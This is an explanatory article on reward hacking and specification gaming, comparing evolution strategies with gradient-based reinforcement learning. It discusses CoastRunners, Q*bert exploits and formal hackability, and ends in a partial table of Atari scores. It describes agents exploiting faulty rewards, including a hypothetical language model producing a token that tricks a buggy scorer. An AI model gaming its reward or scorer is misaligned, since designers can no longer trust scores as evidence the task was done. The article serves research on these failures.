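# Unintended solutions found by black-box optimisers and by gradient-based reinforcement learning

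## The two families of optimiser and what counts as an unintended solution

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a numerical reward. A designer writes the rule that assigns the reward, and an algorithm called an optimiser adjusts the program to earn more of it. The rule rarely covers everything the designer has in mind, so training can produce behaviour that nobody wanted, either a loophole that earns a high score or a poor routine that never improves. There are two kinds of optimiser. Gradient-based methods use calculus to adjust the program's internal numbers so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Black-box methods test altered copies of the program and use only their scores. Evidence on whether the choice of optimiser affects which unintended behaviour results is scattered across studies of video games, simulated robots and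 language models.

### A boat race as the running example

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a much-cited case involving CoastRunners, a video game about a boat race. Most people take the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and get none for progress round the course. Clark and Amodei assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing quickly, and included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

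The trained agent settled in an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a large circle and repeatedly knocked over the same three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Its score was also higher than is possible by completing the course in the normal way.

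The *policy* is the function that chooses the boat's actions from what is on the screen. It is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers called weights, written $\theta$. One run of the game from start to end is an *episode*, and the total reward over an episode is the *return*. The game and the policy can both involve chance, so the optimiser's objective is the average return, written $J(\pi)$ for a policy $\pi$. The boat's finishing position doesn't count towards $J(\pi)$ unless the designer includes it in the reward. Points are a *proxy reward*, which is the reward that the optimiser raises, as distinct from what the designer wants.

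Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, interpret the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, which rewards steps towards a goal to make the goal easier to learn. The shaping reward changed the best policy from racing to circling. They attribute such outcomes to the task specification, not to a flaw in the learning algorithm. They add that this kind of result is a good sign for someone who only wants to know how well an algorithm collects points.

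### Exploits and stalls

An *unintended solution* is any policy the optimiser settles on that is not what the designer meant. The lagoon loop is an *exploit*, meaning that it scores high on the proxy reward while failing the designer's intent. Many authors call this reward hacking. Krakovna and colleagues give another example, in which a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm learned to flip the block over.

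Black-box methods have also long produced unintended solutions. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. In one, the experimenters wanted networks that learn during their lifetime which objects are food and which are poison. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could score perfectly by treating each object as the opposite of the last one. The best networks ignored nearly all their sensory input. Lehman and colleagues remark that a loophole is often simpler to reach than the intended behaviour, which makes any search more likely to end there.

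A *stall* is a different failure, in which a policy scores poorly but the optimiser cannot leave it because nearby policies score worse or no better. For example, a CoastRunners boat early in training might hit two targets and then ram a pier. If every small change to its steering makes it miss a target before it clears the pier, every change lowers the score, and the boat keeps ramming the pier. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) describes a maze that has this property because a simulated robot is rewarded for its straight-line closeness to the goal. Dead ends lay close to the goal, and none of the four reward-seeking methods tested, from either family, got the robot out.

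The two failures call for different responses. A designer can see a stall in the training curve because the score stops rising at a disappointing level. An exploit produces a curve that looks like success, so somebody has to watch the boat to notice it. A stronger search may fix a stall, but it may also find an exploit if the reward is unchanged.

### When a proxy can be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition. A proxy reward is *hackable* with respect to the true reward if the set of available policies contains two, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

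$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the score but makes the real outcome worse. In CoastRunners, $\pi$ finishes the race and $\pi'$ circles in the lagoon.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that assigns 1 to the attic, 1 to the bedroom and 0 to the kitchen is incomplete but unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher on it while being worth less to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic (proxy 1, true value 1) scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen (proxy 0, true value 2). Whether a proxy can safely ignore differences in value also depends on the exact numbers. A proxy that gives 1 per room is unhackable when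 the true values of the attic, bedroom and kitchen are 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen's value rises to 3, the proxy becomes hackable, because the attic and bedroom together score higher than the kitchen alone but are worth only 2.5.

The central theorem covers all policies, including those that choose actions at random, in an environment with finitely many states and actions. Leaving aside rewards that rate every policy the same, a proxy is unhackable over this set only if it ranks all policies in exactly the same order as the true reward. This is because average return is a sum, over states and actions, of the reward there multiplied by how often the policy visits (with later visits discounted), which makes it a linear function of the visit counts. Policies that mix their actions in slightly different proportions fill out a solid region in the space of those counts. If two linear functions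 rank the points of such a region differently, one must rise while the other falls along some direction within it. The theorem also holds if only policies that already do well on the proxy are considered, since those fill out a solid region too. For any finite list of distinct policies, however, such as the eight combinations of rooms, there are unhackable proxies that differ from the true reward.

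So almost every practical proxy is hackable, and we can predict little about a given training run from that label alone. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They cite experiments in which Pan and colleagues built faulty proxies by hand and saw hacking in five of nine settings. Skalse and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about the path that optimisation takes through the policies. They suggest refining the definition by measuring hackability in proportion to the probability that optimisation encounters a given sequence of policies, a probability that depends on the optimiser.

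*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) instead requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, and uses that policy's performance as the threshold. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the condition by calling a proxy hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy does. If the reference is ordinary human play, a boat that never finishes falls below the threshold. This is closer to everyday usage, because the term applies only when a policy is bad by some sensible standard. But the condition concerns the best possible policy for the proxy, which a real optimiser with a limited budget may never reach.

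### What each family consumes and changes

*Evolution strategies* (ES) and *genetic algorithms* are black-box optimisers that use one number per episode, the return. ES changes the weights of a central policy by moving them towards randomly perturbed copies that scored well. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) revived the method for neural networks. Genetic algorithms maintain a population of policies and form each new generation from randomly mutated copies of the previous generation's best scorers.

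*Random search* refers to two different procedures. Such and colleagues use the term for drawing many unrelated policies at random and keeping the best. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, use it for a step-by-step method that perturbs one policy in random directions and moves it according to the difference in return. They regard ES as a more elaborate version of this method.

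Gradient-based reinforcement learning includes *policy gradient* methods and *Q-learning*. Policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE, TRPO, PPO and A3C, learn from the states, actions and rewards of sampled episodes. They use backpropagation to compute how each weight affected the choice of action, then change the weights to make better-rewarded actions more likely. Q-learning uses a similar step-by-step record to train a network that estimates the return that will follow each action in each state. The policy then takes the action with the highest estimate. DQN is the best-known version of Q-learning.

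The names of the two families can mislead. Such and colleagues class ES as gradient-based, because its averaged random steps approximate the slope of the return, and they reserve "gradient-free" for the genetic algorithm. Here, a method counts as black-box if it never differentiates the policy. Neither family needs to differentiate the game or the reward rule, so both can exploit a bug in a simulator. Mania and colleagues point out that policy gradients and random search can draw on the same information, complete runs of a fixed policy, but use it differently.

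For language models, one answer is an episode, each token (a word or piece of a word) is an action, and the answer's score is the return. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied ES to all the weights of models with billions of parameters, using only 30 perturbed copies per step. The usual gradient-based alternative is GRPO, a policy gradient method that rates each sampled answer against a group of others. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) also compares ES with GRPO.

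### How far training moves a policy

Work on language models often measures how far an optimiser has moved a model from where it began. The standard measure is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) of the trained model's output distribution $\pi$ from the original's, $\pi_0$:

$$D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

Suppose a model gives only two kinds of answer, a correct one and one that merely tricks the scoring program, and gives each half the time before training. If training raises the share of tricks to 90 percent, the trained model's KL divergence from the original is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5) \approx 0.37$. If the original model instead used the trick in 1 percent of answers and training raised that to 50 percent, the divergence would be $0.5\ln(0.5/0.01) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.99) \approx 1.61$, more than four times as large. An unchanged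 model has a divergence of zero. The divergence compares outputs, so it need not reflect how much the weights have changed.

The second model moved much further from the original than the first did, yet it exploits the scorer less often. Wahi (2026) argues more generally, in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, that distance from the original model is not enough by itself to rank methods by their exposure to exploits. The paper is a theoretical comparison without new training experiments. An optimiser can move a model a long way in directions where the proxy remains accurate, or a short way to an exploit that the original model already produced fairly often.

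### Why the optimiser could matter

The reward determines which policies score well, but which of them training reaches depends on the optimiser, its starting point and its budget. Wahi makes this distinction between the behaviour a class of policies can represent and the behaviour a particular optimiser discovers in it. No method used on large networks is guaranteed to reach the highest-scoring policy. If every method always did, the choice of method would make no difference.

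Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification for unintended solutions but accept that the algorithm affects the outcome. They argue that, given a slightly wrong reward, a very good algorithm might find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm would miss it and end up closer to what the designer wanted. On this view, the strength of the search matters, whichever family the optimiser belongs to. Salimans and colleagues report a qualitative difference instead. ES taught a simulated humanoid to walk sideways and backwards, gaits that they never observed with TRPO. They do not say how often these gaits appeared, and an odd gait is not necessarily an exploit, but the observation suggests that two methods can settle on different behaviour on the same task.

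Qiu and colleagues make the strongest claim, that evolution strategies are less prone to reward hacking than reinforcement learning because they optimise a whole cloud of perturbed models, which is harder to hack than a single solution. The anecdotes collected by Lehman and colleagues, including one about a bug in the Atari game Q\*bert, are evidence against any general immunity of black-box search, but they don't give a failure rate for either family. Clark and Amodei trained a reinforcement learning agent on CoastRunners and report no black-box run for comparison. Their result therefore doesn't show whether an evolution strategy with the same policy network, the same proxy reward and a comparable budget would also have steered the boat into the lagoon, finished the race, or stalled before doing either.

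## Noise in the weights or noise in the actions

An optimiser can only reinforce behaviour that has occurred in training, so a boat that never enters the lagoon won't learn to circle there. Both families therefore need random variation. A policy gradient method keeps the network the same during an episode and randomly samples each action from the probabilities the network assigns. An evolution strategy instead varies the weights, so each episode uses a slightly different network with the same quirks throughout. Salimans and colleagues compare the methods on this basis, and the difference affects which exploits a search is likely to find.

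### One update of each method

An ES update starts from the current weights $\theta$. The optimiser draws $n$ lists of random numbers, $\epsilon_1, \dots, \epsilon_n$, each as long as the list of weights, with every entry taken from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It multiplies each list by the perturbation scale $\sigma$, adds the result to $\theta$, runs the perturbed network for one episode and records the return $F_i$. It then changes the weights by

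$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i\,\epsilon_i,$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The higher a perturbation's return, the harder it pulls the weights in its own direction.

Salimans and colleagues test perturbations in mirrored pairs, $\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$, so only the difference between the two returns matters. Suppose the boat's policy has just two weights, $\sigma$ is 0.1, and $\epsilon = (1.2, -0.5)$. The policy earns 14 points when $\sigma\epsilon$ is added to its weights and 10 when it is subtracted. The estimated gradient is $\frac{14-10}{2 \times 0.1} \times (1.2, -0.5) = (24, -10)$. With a learning rate of 0.001, the first weight rises by 0.024 and the second falls by 0.010. This calculation does not depend on which action earned the four extra points.

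REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, runs the unperturbed network and samples an action at each step. For each step, backpropagation computes the gradient of the log probability of the chosen action, which is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. The optimiser sums these gradients over the episode and multiplies the sum by the return. It usually first subtracts a baseline from the return, such as the average return, so that the actions in a worse-than-average episode become less likely.

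Suppose that at one step the boat's network gives "left" a probability of 0.7 and "right" 0.3, and the agent samples "right". The network computes these probabilities from a score for each action, and the gradient of the log-probability of "right" is $+0.7$ for the score of "right" and $-0.7$ for the score of "left". If the episode earns 4 points more than the baseline, the algorithm multiplies these gradients by 4, giving $+2.8$ and $-2.8$, and backpropagation uses the results to compute changes to the weights. In this basic version, the algorithm also multiplies the gradients for every other action in the episode by 4, including any action that made the result worse.

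### The two objectives

Salimans and colleagues write $R(\mathbf{a})$ for the return that follows a sequence of actions $\mathbf{a}$. With noise $\epsilon$ in the choice of actions, the objective and its gradient are

$$F_{PG}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\, R(\mathbf{a}(\epsilon,\theta)), \qquad \nabla_\theta F_{PG}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\{R(\mathbf{a}(\epsilon,\theta))\,\nabla_\theta \log p(\mathbf{a}(\epsilon,\theta);\theta)\}.$$

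With noise $\xi$ in the weights, so that the network actually runs with $\tilde\theta = \theta + \xi$, they are

$$F_{ES}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\, R(\mathbf{a}(\xi,\theta)), \qquad \nabla_\theta F_{ES}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\{R(\mathbf{a}(\xi,\theta))\,\nabla_\theta \log p(\tilde\theta;\theta)\}.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the noise. Both gradients multiply the return by the gradient of a log-probability, either of the sampled actions or of the sampled weights. For normal noise, $\xi = \sigma\epsilon$, the log-probability gradient for the weights is $\epsilon/\sigma$, which gives the ES update above. ES does not need backpropagation because it differentiates only the probability of its own noise.

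$F_{ES}$ is the *smoothed objective*, the average return over all perturbed copies of the policy. ES follows the gradient of this objective, which it estimates from scores alone. The smoothing matters most where the return jumps. Suppose one weight decides whether the boat turns into the lagoon, and the return is 0 when the weight is negative and 1 when it is positive. The slope of the unsmoothed return is zero on either side of the jump, so it gives no direction to move in. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and the weight at $-0.1$, about 16 percent of perturbed copies land beyond the jump, and the smoothed objective has a slope of about 2.4 towards it. With $\sigma = 0.01$ and the same weight, the jump is ten standard deviations away, so almost no copies cross it. Sampling the actions also smooths the return, because a small change in the weights then changes the probability of turning only slightly.

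As $\sigma$ shrinks, the smoothed objective approaches the original one. The entries of $\epsilon$ average zero, so subtracting the unperturbed return $F(\theta)$ leaves the ES gradient unchanged:

$$\nabla_\theta F_{ES}(\theta) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\{(F(\theta+\sigma\epsilon)-F(\theta))\,\epsilon\}.$$

If the return is smooth, a small perturbation changes it by about $\sigma\,\epsilon\cdot\nabla F(\theta)$. The two factors of $\sigma$ cancel, and because the entries of $\epsilon$ are independent with variance 1, the average of $(\epsilon\cdot\nabla F)\,\epsilon$ is exactly $\nabla F$. The result is a finite-difference estimate of the ordinary gradient, based on the change in score after a small step. If the policy samples its actions and $F$ is its average return, the ordinary gradient is also the policy gradient, so at small $\sigma$ the two families push the weights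 in the same direction on average. Mania and colleagues make the same point about their random search, whose steps estimate the gradient of a smoothed objective close to the original when the noise is small.

### How small is small?

Even a small $\sigma$ can move the weights of a large network a long way. Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2020), in *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences*, calculate that a perturbation of $d$ weights is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ long, and that in high dimensions nearly all perturbations have almost exactly this length. The perturbed copies therefore form a thin spherical shell around the central policy. For a humanoid controller with 167,000 weights and a $\sigma$ of 0.02, the shell has a radius of about 8.

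If the policy's behaviour varies continuously with the weights and the shell is small, improving the average over the shell amounts to improving its centre. Whether 8 is small depends on how sharply the return varies around the central policy. In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) argued that a larger $\sigma$ draws ES towards regions where the perturbed copies also score well, and so possibly away from narrow peaks. In response, Raisbeck and colleagues wrote that they suspect ES owes its success to the ordinary gradient, and that ES is unlikely to work well when $\sigma$ is too large to approximate that gradient.

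Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) prove a sharper condition in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*. For a broad class of objectives, including some with jumps, the ES update converges to the ordinary derivative as the number of weights $d$ grows, if $\sigma$ shrinks faster than $1/\sqrt{d}$. This condition requires the shell's radius to shrink towards zero. The paper also identifies a critical regime at larger noise scales and another in which the update diverges.

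The same paper introduces EGGROLL, a version of ES that builds each perturbation of a weight matrix from two much thinner matrices. This reduces computation enough to test more than a million perturbed copies per update. Sarkar and colleagues report that EGGROLL is competitive with GRPO at training language models on reasoning tasks. Two methods that follow nearly the same gradient should get similar scores, but similar scores are only weak evidence that they do, because different sequences of updates can lead to the same score. It also remains unclear from these scores whether the two methods would exploit a faulty scorer equally often.

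Even when $\sigma$ is small, ES estimates the gradient from a limited number of copies, so its estimate contains some error. Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, measured this error on MNIST, a standard handwritten-digit recognition task. On this task, backpropagation can compute the exact gradient for each batch of images, so they could compare the ES estimate with it directly. Their network had about 3.3 million weights, and $\sigma$ was 0.002.

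With 10,000 perturbed copies per update, the correlation between the ES gradient estimate and the exact gradient averaged 3.9 percent. The exact gradients from two different random batches correlated at about 39 percent. Yet after 2,000 updates ES reached 96.99 percent accuracy, against 98.69 percent for ordinary gradient descent. Raising the correlation about fivefold, to 20 percent, took about 274,000 copies, roughly 27 times as many. This is consistent with the correlation growing with the square root of the number of copies.

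Zhang and colleagues then imitated ES by adding random noise to the exact gradient until the noisy gradient correlated with the exact one as closely as the ES estimate did. The imitation's learning curve was almost identical to that of ES, including the small fluctuations. On this task, ES at a small $\sigma$ behaved like gradient descent with a noisy gradient. If the result carries over to reinforcement learning, there is little reason to expect small noise in the weights to produce different unintended solutions.

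The MNIST result may not carry over to games, where randomness in the environment can give the same policy different returns in two episodes. MNIST scores have no such randomness. Zhang and colleagues expect that ES would need a larger $\sigma$ in games to make the effect of a perturbation distinguishable from this noise, and they note that ES departs further from finite differences as $\sigma$ grows.

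### Episode length, discounting and the number of weights

The two estimates can agree on average and still differ in how much they scatter. Salimans and colleagues approximate the variance of each as a product:

$$\mathrm{Var}[\nabla_\theta F_{PG}] \approx \mathrm{Var}[R(\mathbf{a})]\;\mathrm{Var}[\nabla_\theta \log p(\mathbf{a};\theta)],$$
$$\mathrm{Var}[\nabla_\theta F_{ES}] \approx \mathrm{Var}[R(\mathbf{a})]\;\mathrm{Var}[\nabla_\theta \log p(\tilde\theta;\theta)].$$

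If both methods explore about equally, the first factor is similar for both. In the policy gradient, the second factor comes from a sum of $T$ uncorrelated terms, one for each step of the episode, so the variance grows roughly in proportion to $T$. An episode of 2,000 steps then gives about ten times the variance of one with 200 steps, and an equally precise estimate needs about ten times as many episodes. ES draws its noise once per episode, so $T$ does not appear in its second factor. The argument holds if no single action correlates much with the return and the policy gradient method is plain REINFORCE with a good baseline.

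Salimans and colleagues tested the prediction on the video game Pong. They varied the frame-skip (the number of frames for which the game repeats each action) from 1 to 4, which changes how many decisions the agent makes per game. ES learned about equally fast at every setting, converging in around 100 updates each time.

Policy gradient methods have two common remedies for long episodes. *Discounting* multiplies a reward that arrives $k$ steps after an action by $\gamma^k$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1, so that distant rewards hardly count towards that action. A *value function* is a second network that estimates the return still to come from each state. The optimiser can use this estimate instead of the long, noisy sequence of rewards that actually followed. Both remedies reduce the effective number of steps, but discounting can bias the gradient when actions have lasting effects, and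 a value function can bias it when its estimates are wrong.

Discounting can favour an unintended solution over the intended one. Suppose CoastRunners awarded a 1,000-point bonus for finishing, and the boat reached the finish 300 steps after choosing between the track and the lagoon. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bonus would be worth $1000 \times 0.99^{300} \approx 49$ points at the moment of choice, while targets hit within the next ten steps would keep at least 90 percent of their value. A discounted policy gradient might then choose the lagoon even if racing earned the higher total. ES compares undiscounted totals, so it would not have this reason to prefer the lagoon. However, it would also count the full value of an exploit whose reward comes late, so the absence of discounting is no general protection.

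ES pays for its indifference to episode length with a dependence on the number of weights. Vemula, Sun and Bagnell (2019), in *Contrasting Exploration in Parameter and Action Space*, derived upper limits on the number of samples that each kind of search needs to reach a nearly flat point of the objective, where the squared length of the gradient is on average at most some tolerance $\tau$. For a policy with $d$ weights whose actions consist of $p$ numbers, in episodes of $H$ steps, the limits grow as

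$$\frac{d^2}{\tau^3}\ \text{ for noise in the weights}, \qquad \frac{p^2H^4}{\tau^4}\ \text{ for noise in the actions}.$$

Doubling the number of weights multiplies only the first limit, by 4, and doubling the episode length multiplies only the second, by 16. The second limit does not depend on the number of weights because backpropagation gives the exact effect of every weight on the action, so the optimiser needs trials only to determine which actions are better.

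Vemula and colleagues assume smooth objectives and a total reward that stays within a fixed limit regardless of episode length. Their action-noise method is simpler than TRPO or PPO. It perturbs one action at a random step, then lets the policy continue undisturbed. The results are upper limits on the number of samples needed, so either method may need far fewer in practice.

Their experiments agree with the direction of the theory. They turned MNIST into a one-step game in which a network with 21,840 weights classifies a digit and receives $+1$ or $-1$. REINFORCE learned faster than the random search of Mania and colleagues. They then trained small linear policies to control two simulated bodies, Swimmer and HalfCheetah, giving both methods the same number of samples at each episode length. Noise in the actions worked better in short episodes and noise in the weights worked better in longer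 ones, the longest being 200 steps.

Qiu and colleagues used ES to train language models with billions of weights, using 30 perturbed copies per step. Taken literally, a limit that grows with the square of the number of weights would rule this out. Salimans and colleagues argue that the difficulty of the problem matters more than the number of weights. For example, giving a linear model every input twice doubles its weights without making the task harder, and ES behaves exactly as before once the noise and the learning rate are halved. On Atari games, they got slightly better results with a larger network than with a smaller one.

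These sample counts concern how quickly a search reaches a flat point, where small changes to the policy barely affect the reward. That point may be the peak of the intended behaviour, the peak of an exploit, or a place where the search has stalled. A method that handles long episodes better may therefore simply reach an exploit sooner.

### Which exploits each kind of noise finds

Two invented examples show how the place where noise is added can change what a search finds. In the first, a game has four buttons, and a bug awards a huge score to a player who presses one particular button 20 times in a row. An untrained policy that picks buttons uniformly at random has a chance of $(1/4)^{20}$, or about 9 in $10^{13}$, of doing so from any given step. An episode of 1,000 steps has 981 possible starting steps, so a million episodes would give less than one chance in a thousand of triggering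 the bug even once.

Suppose that ES tests 800 perturbed networks and that one in 100 of them always presses that button. About eight networks would then trigger the bug in the first round. This assumption is plausible because Salimans and colleagues found that, in some Atari games, randomly perturbed networks tended to take one specific action whatever was on the screen. They regarded this as poor exploration and changed the network design to make its actions depend more on small differences in the image. Repeating one action uncovers the 20-press bug quickly, but it makes it harder to find any behaviour, intended or not, that needs different buttons in different situations.

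The gap between the methods also depends on how far training has progressed. If the policy already presses the right button 90 percent of the time, sampling its actions has a $0.9^{20}$ chance, about 12 percent, of producing 20 such presses in a row. A reward for partial progress would help the policy reach that point. If five presses in a row earned a reward, uniform sampling would find it about once in every thousand attempts, and a policy gradient could then make those presses more likely.

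In the second example, noise in the actions has the advantage. A bug in a scoring program gives full marks to any answer that contains a certain token, and a language model chooses this token with probability 0.001 at each position. If the model samples its tokens, an answer of 100 tokens contains the exploit with probability $1 - 0.999^{100}$, or about 10 percent. In a group of 64 sampled answers, about six would earn full marks through the bug, and a policy gradient would immediately make the token more likely where it occurred.

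*Greedy decoding* always picks the most probable token, so the unperturbed model never produces the exploit. A perturbed copy produces it only if the change in weights makes the exploit's token the most probable one at some position. Suppose that token has a probability of 0.001 and the leading alternative 0.6. The perturbation must then shift the difference between their log-probabilities by $\ln(0.6/0.001) \approx 6.4$. If the shift is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the chance of this at a given position is below one in ten billion. With a standard deviation of 2, it is about 7 in 10,000. Whether ES finds the exploit can therefore depend on the noise scale $\sigma$.

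An ES run could also sample its tokens, and then about 10 percent of its answers would contain the exploit too. Most of these would arise by chance rather than because of the perturbation. ES would move towards the exploit only to the extent that some perturbations made the token more probable and measurably raised the scores of those copies. Part of the protection in the second example therefore comes from greedy decoding, and sampling would remove it even with the same optimiser.

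ES, which adds noise to the weights, tends to find exploits that require persistent behaviour, such as the 20-press sequence. A policy gradient, which relies on noise in the actions, tends to find exploits that a brief accident can trigger, such as a magic token. Judging which method is safer therefore requires some knowledge of the loopholes in the reward.

### The humanoid gaits

Salimans and colleagues saw some humanoids trained with ES walk sideways or backward, which they never saw with TRPO. This may be an example of such a difference. They take the gaits as a sign that ES explores differently from TRPO. This is plausible because a weight perturbation that biases movement in the wrong direction does so at every step of the episode, whereas independent noise in the actions tends to cancel out.

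But "never" is weak evidence without the number of runs. If TRPO produced no backward walk in six runs, the true rate could still be as high as 39 percent, since at that rate six runs would produce none about 5 percent of the time. A fair comparison would also need equal numbers of runs and the same rule for what counts as a distinct gait.

The methods also differed in ways other than where they added noise. TRPO limits how far each update can move the policy's action probabilities, as measured by KL divergence. This could keep a humanoid in the first gait that works, however it explores. ES also used up to ten times as much data as TRPO on the harder control tasks in the same paper. The observation shows that ES can reach these gaits, but not how much weight noise contributed compared with these other differences.

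Mania and colleagues provide better evidence that noise in the weights produces varied gaits. They used random search to train linear policies, instead of neural networks, on the humanoid with 100 random seeds (starting values for the random number generator). Some humanoids hopped on one leg, some walked backwards and others moved in a swirl. These gaits appeared on seeds where training was slow. A study with three or six seeds, which was common at the time, could easily have missed them. Mania and colleagues did not run TRPO on the same 100 seeds, so their result doesn't show how varied its gaits would have been.

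They also point out that others had already seen humanoids with multiple gaits, citing *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments* (2017), which trained simulated bodies on obstacle courses with a distributed version of PPO. PPO puts its noise in the actions. The courses may have encouraged some of the variety, so the gaits are not directly comparable with those from ES, but the results do show that a humanoid can learn multiple gaits without noise in the weights.

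A humanoid that walks backwards at full speed may have done what the designer asked for, if the reward depends on distance covered and not on which way the body faces. The gaits are evidence of how varied a search's solutions are, and a more varied search may find a better way to walk as easily as a loophole.

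## Atari games and the form in which the reward reaches each method

The humanoid gaits differ mostly in style. Atari games make it easier to see when a policy has failed to do what the task intended, because each game has a familiar goal as well as a score. The methods can also receive the reward in different forms, a difference separate from exploration noise. Researchers often alter the score before a gradient-based method learns from it, for example by shrinking large rewards or by ending the episode when the player loses a life, whereas the best-known evolution strategies for Atari learn from the total score of a whole game.

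### The canonical evolution strategy experiment

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, asked whether ES needs the refinements that Salimans and colleagues had given it. They went back to a version from the 1970s, which they call canonical ES. In each round it tests 798 perturbed copies of the policy, playing one game with each. It then ranks the copies by score, keeps the best 50, and moves the central policy by a weighted average of their perturbations:

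$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \sigma \sum_{i=1}^{50} w_i\,\epsilon_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\ln 50.5 - \ln i}{\sum_{j=1}^{50} (\ln 50.5 - \ln j)}.$$

Here $\epsilon_1$ is the perturbation of the best copy, $\epsilon_2$ that of the second best, and so on. The other 748 copies do not affect the update.

The policy was a network of about 1.7 million weights, with nearly the same structure as DQN's. It always took the action with the highest output, so exploration came only from the noise in the weights. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained it on eight games: Alien, Beam Rider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They did three runs per game, each lasting ten hours on 400 processors, which they count as five hours on 800. They trained their own reimplementation of Salimans and colleagues' ES for the same amount of computing time. Every trained network then played 30 test games,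 each beginning with up to 30 idle moves to vary the start.

The two versions of ES did about equally well. Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared each method's best, second-best and third-best runs on a game with the other method's run of the same rank. Canonical ES scored significantly higher in 9 of the 24 pairs and significantly lower in 7. These tests compare trained networks over 30 plays each, so they provide little evidence of how the two algorithms would compare over many training runs.

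### Two unintended solutions in Q\*bert

Q\*bert takes place on a pyramid of cubes. *OCAtari* (2023), which presents a set of Atari environments for research, describes the player's task as hopping on every cube to change its colour while avoiding enemies. Canonical ES found two ways to score while doing little of this.

In one solution, the agent collects some points and then stops trying to finish the level. It waits until an enemy is right next to it and jumps off the pyramid. The enemy jumps after it and dies. The agent loses a life, but the points for the kill are enough to earn an extra one, and it keeps repeating the cycle.

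The other solution relies on a bug. The agent completes the first level and then hops from cube to cube, apparently at random. The game fails to move on to the second level, the platforms start to blink, and the score climbs to nearly a million before the episode reaches its limit of 25,000 steps. Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain why this happens. Silicon UK's *‘Evolutionary’ AI Tricks Classic Video Game Q\*bert Into Delivering Points Overdrive* reports that Warren Davis, who worked on the original arcade game, said the behaviour didn't look right but doubted that the arcade version would do the same. If he is right, the fault is in the Atari version, so the original game's designers had no chance to rule the behaviour out.

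The best Q\*bert run averaged 263,242 points with a standard deviation of 433,050. The network did not trigger the bug reliably, and it scored low in 22 of 30 test games. The mean and standard deviation fit eight games of a little under a million points and 22 of a few thousand, so no game scored near the average.

The other two canonical runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137, and the reimplemented ES of Salimans and colleagues averaged 12,775, 5,075 and 4,300. The bug therefore dominated one of the six runs. Three runs of each version are too few to tell whether the two differ in how often they find the bug, because a method that finds it in a third of its runs will miss it in all three about 30 percent of the time. The result also depended on training time. After one hour, no canonical run averaged more than 8,000, so stopping then would have revealed nothing unusual.

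### Stalls in Seaquest and Enduro

In each of two other games, most ES runs settled on the same poor strategy. In Seaquest, where the player controls a submarine, the agent dives to the bottom and fires left and right, occasionally hitting something. It does not react when its oxygen runs low, and soon dies. In Enduro, a driving game, the agent accelerates down the middle of the road and bounces back whenever it hits another car. Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe both strategies as easily reached local optima, and suspect that they are hard for ES to leave because they score much better than random play.

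From these cases they conclude that ES behaves very differently from traditional reinforcement learning, exploiting the game in some places and getting stuck in others. But they based this comparison on watching agents play, and did not train a gradient-based agent themselves. Published scores allow a rough check. Wilson, Luga and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games*, collected results for three improved versions of DQN and two versions of A3C to compare them with small programs they had evolved.

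| Game | Canonical ES, three runs | Evolved programs | A3C, two versions | DQN, three improved versions | Human tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 5,137; 16,673; 263,242 | 770 | 15,149; 21,308 | 11,021 to 14,176 | 13,455 |
| Seaquest | 947; 1,203; 2,850 | 724 | 1,326; 2,355 | 14,498 to 39,097 | 20,182 |
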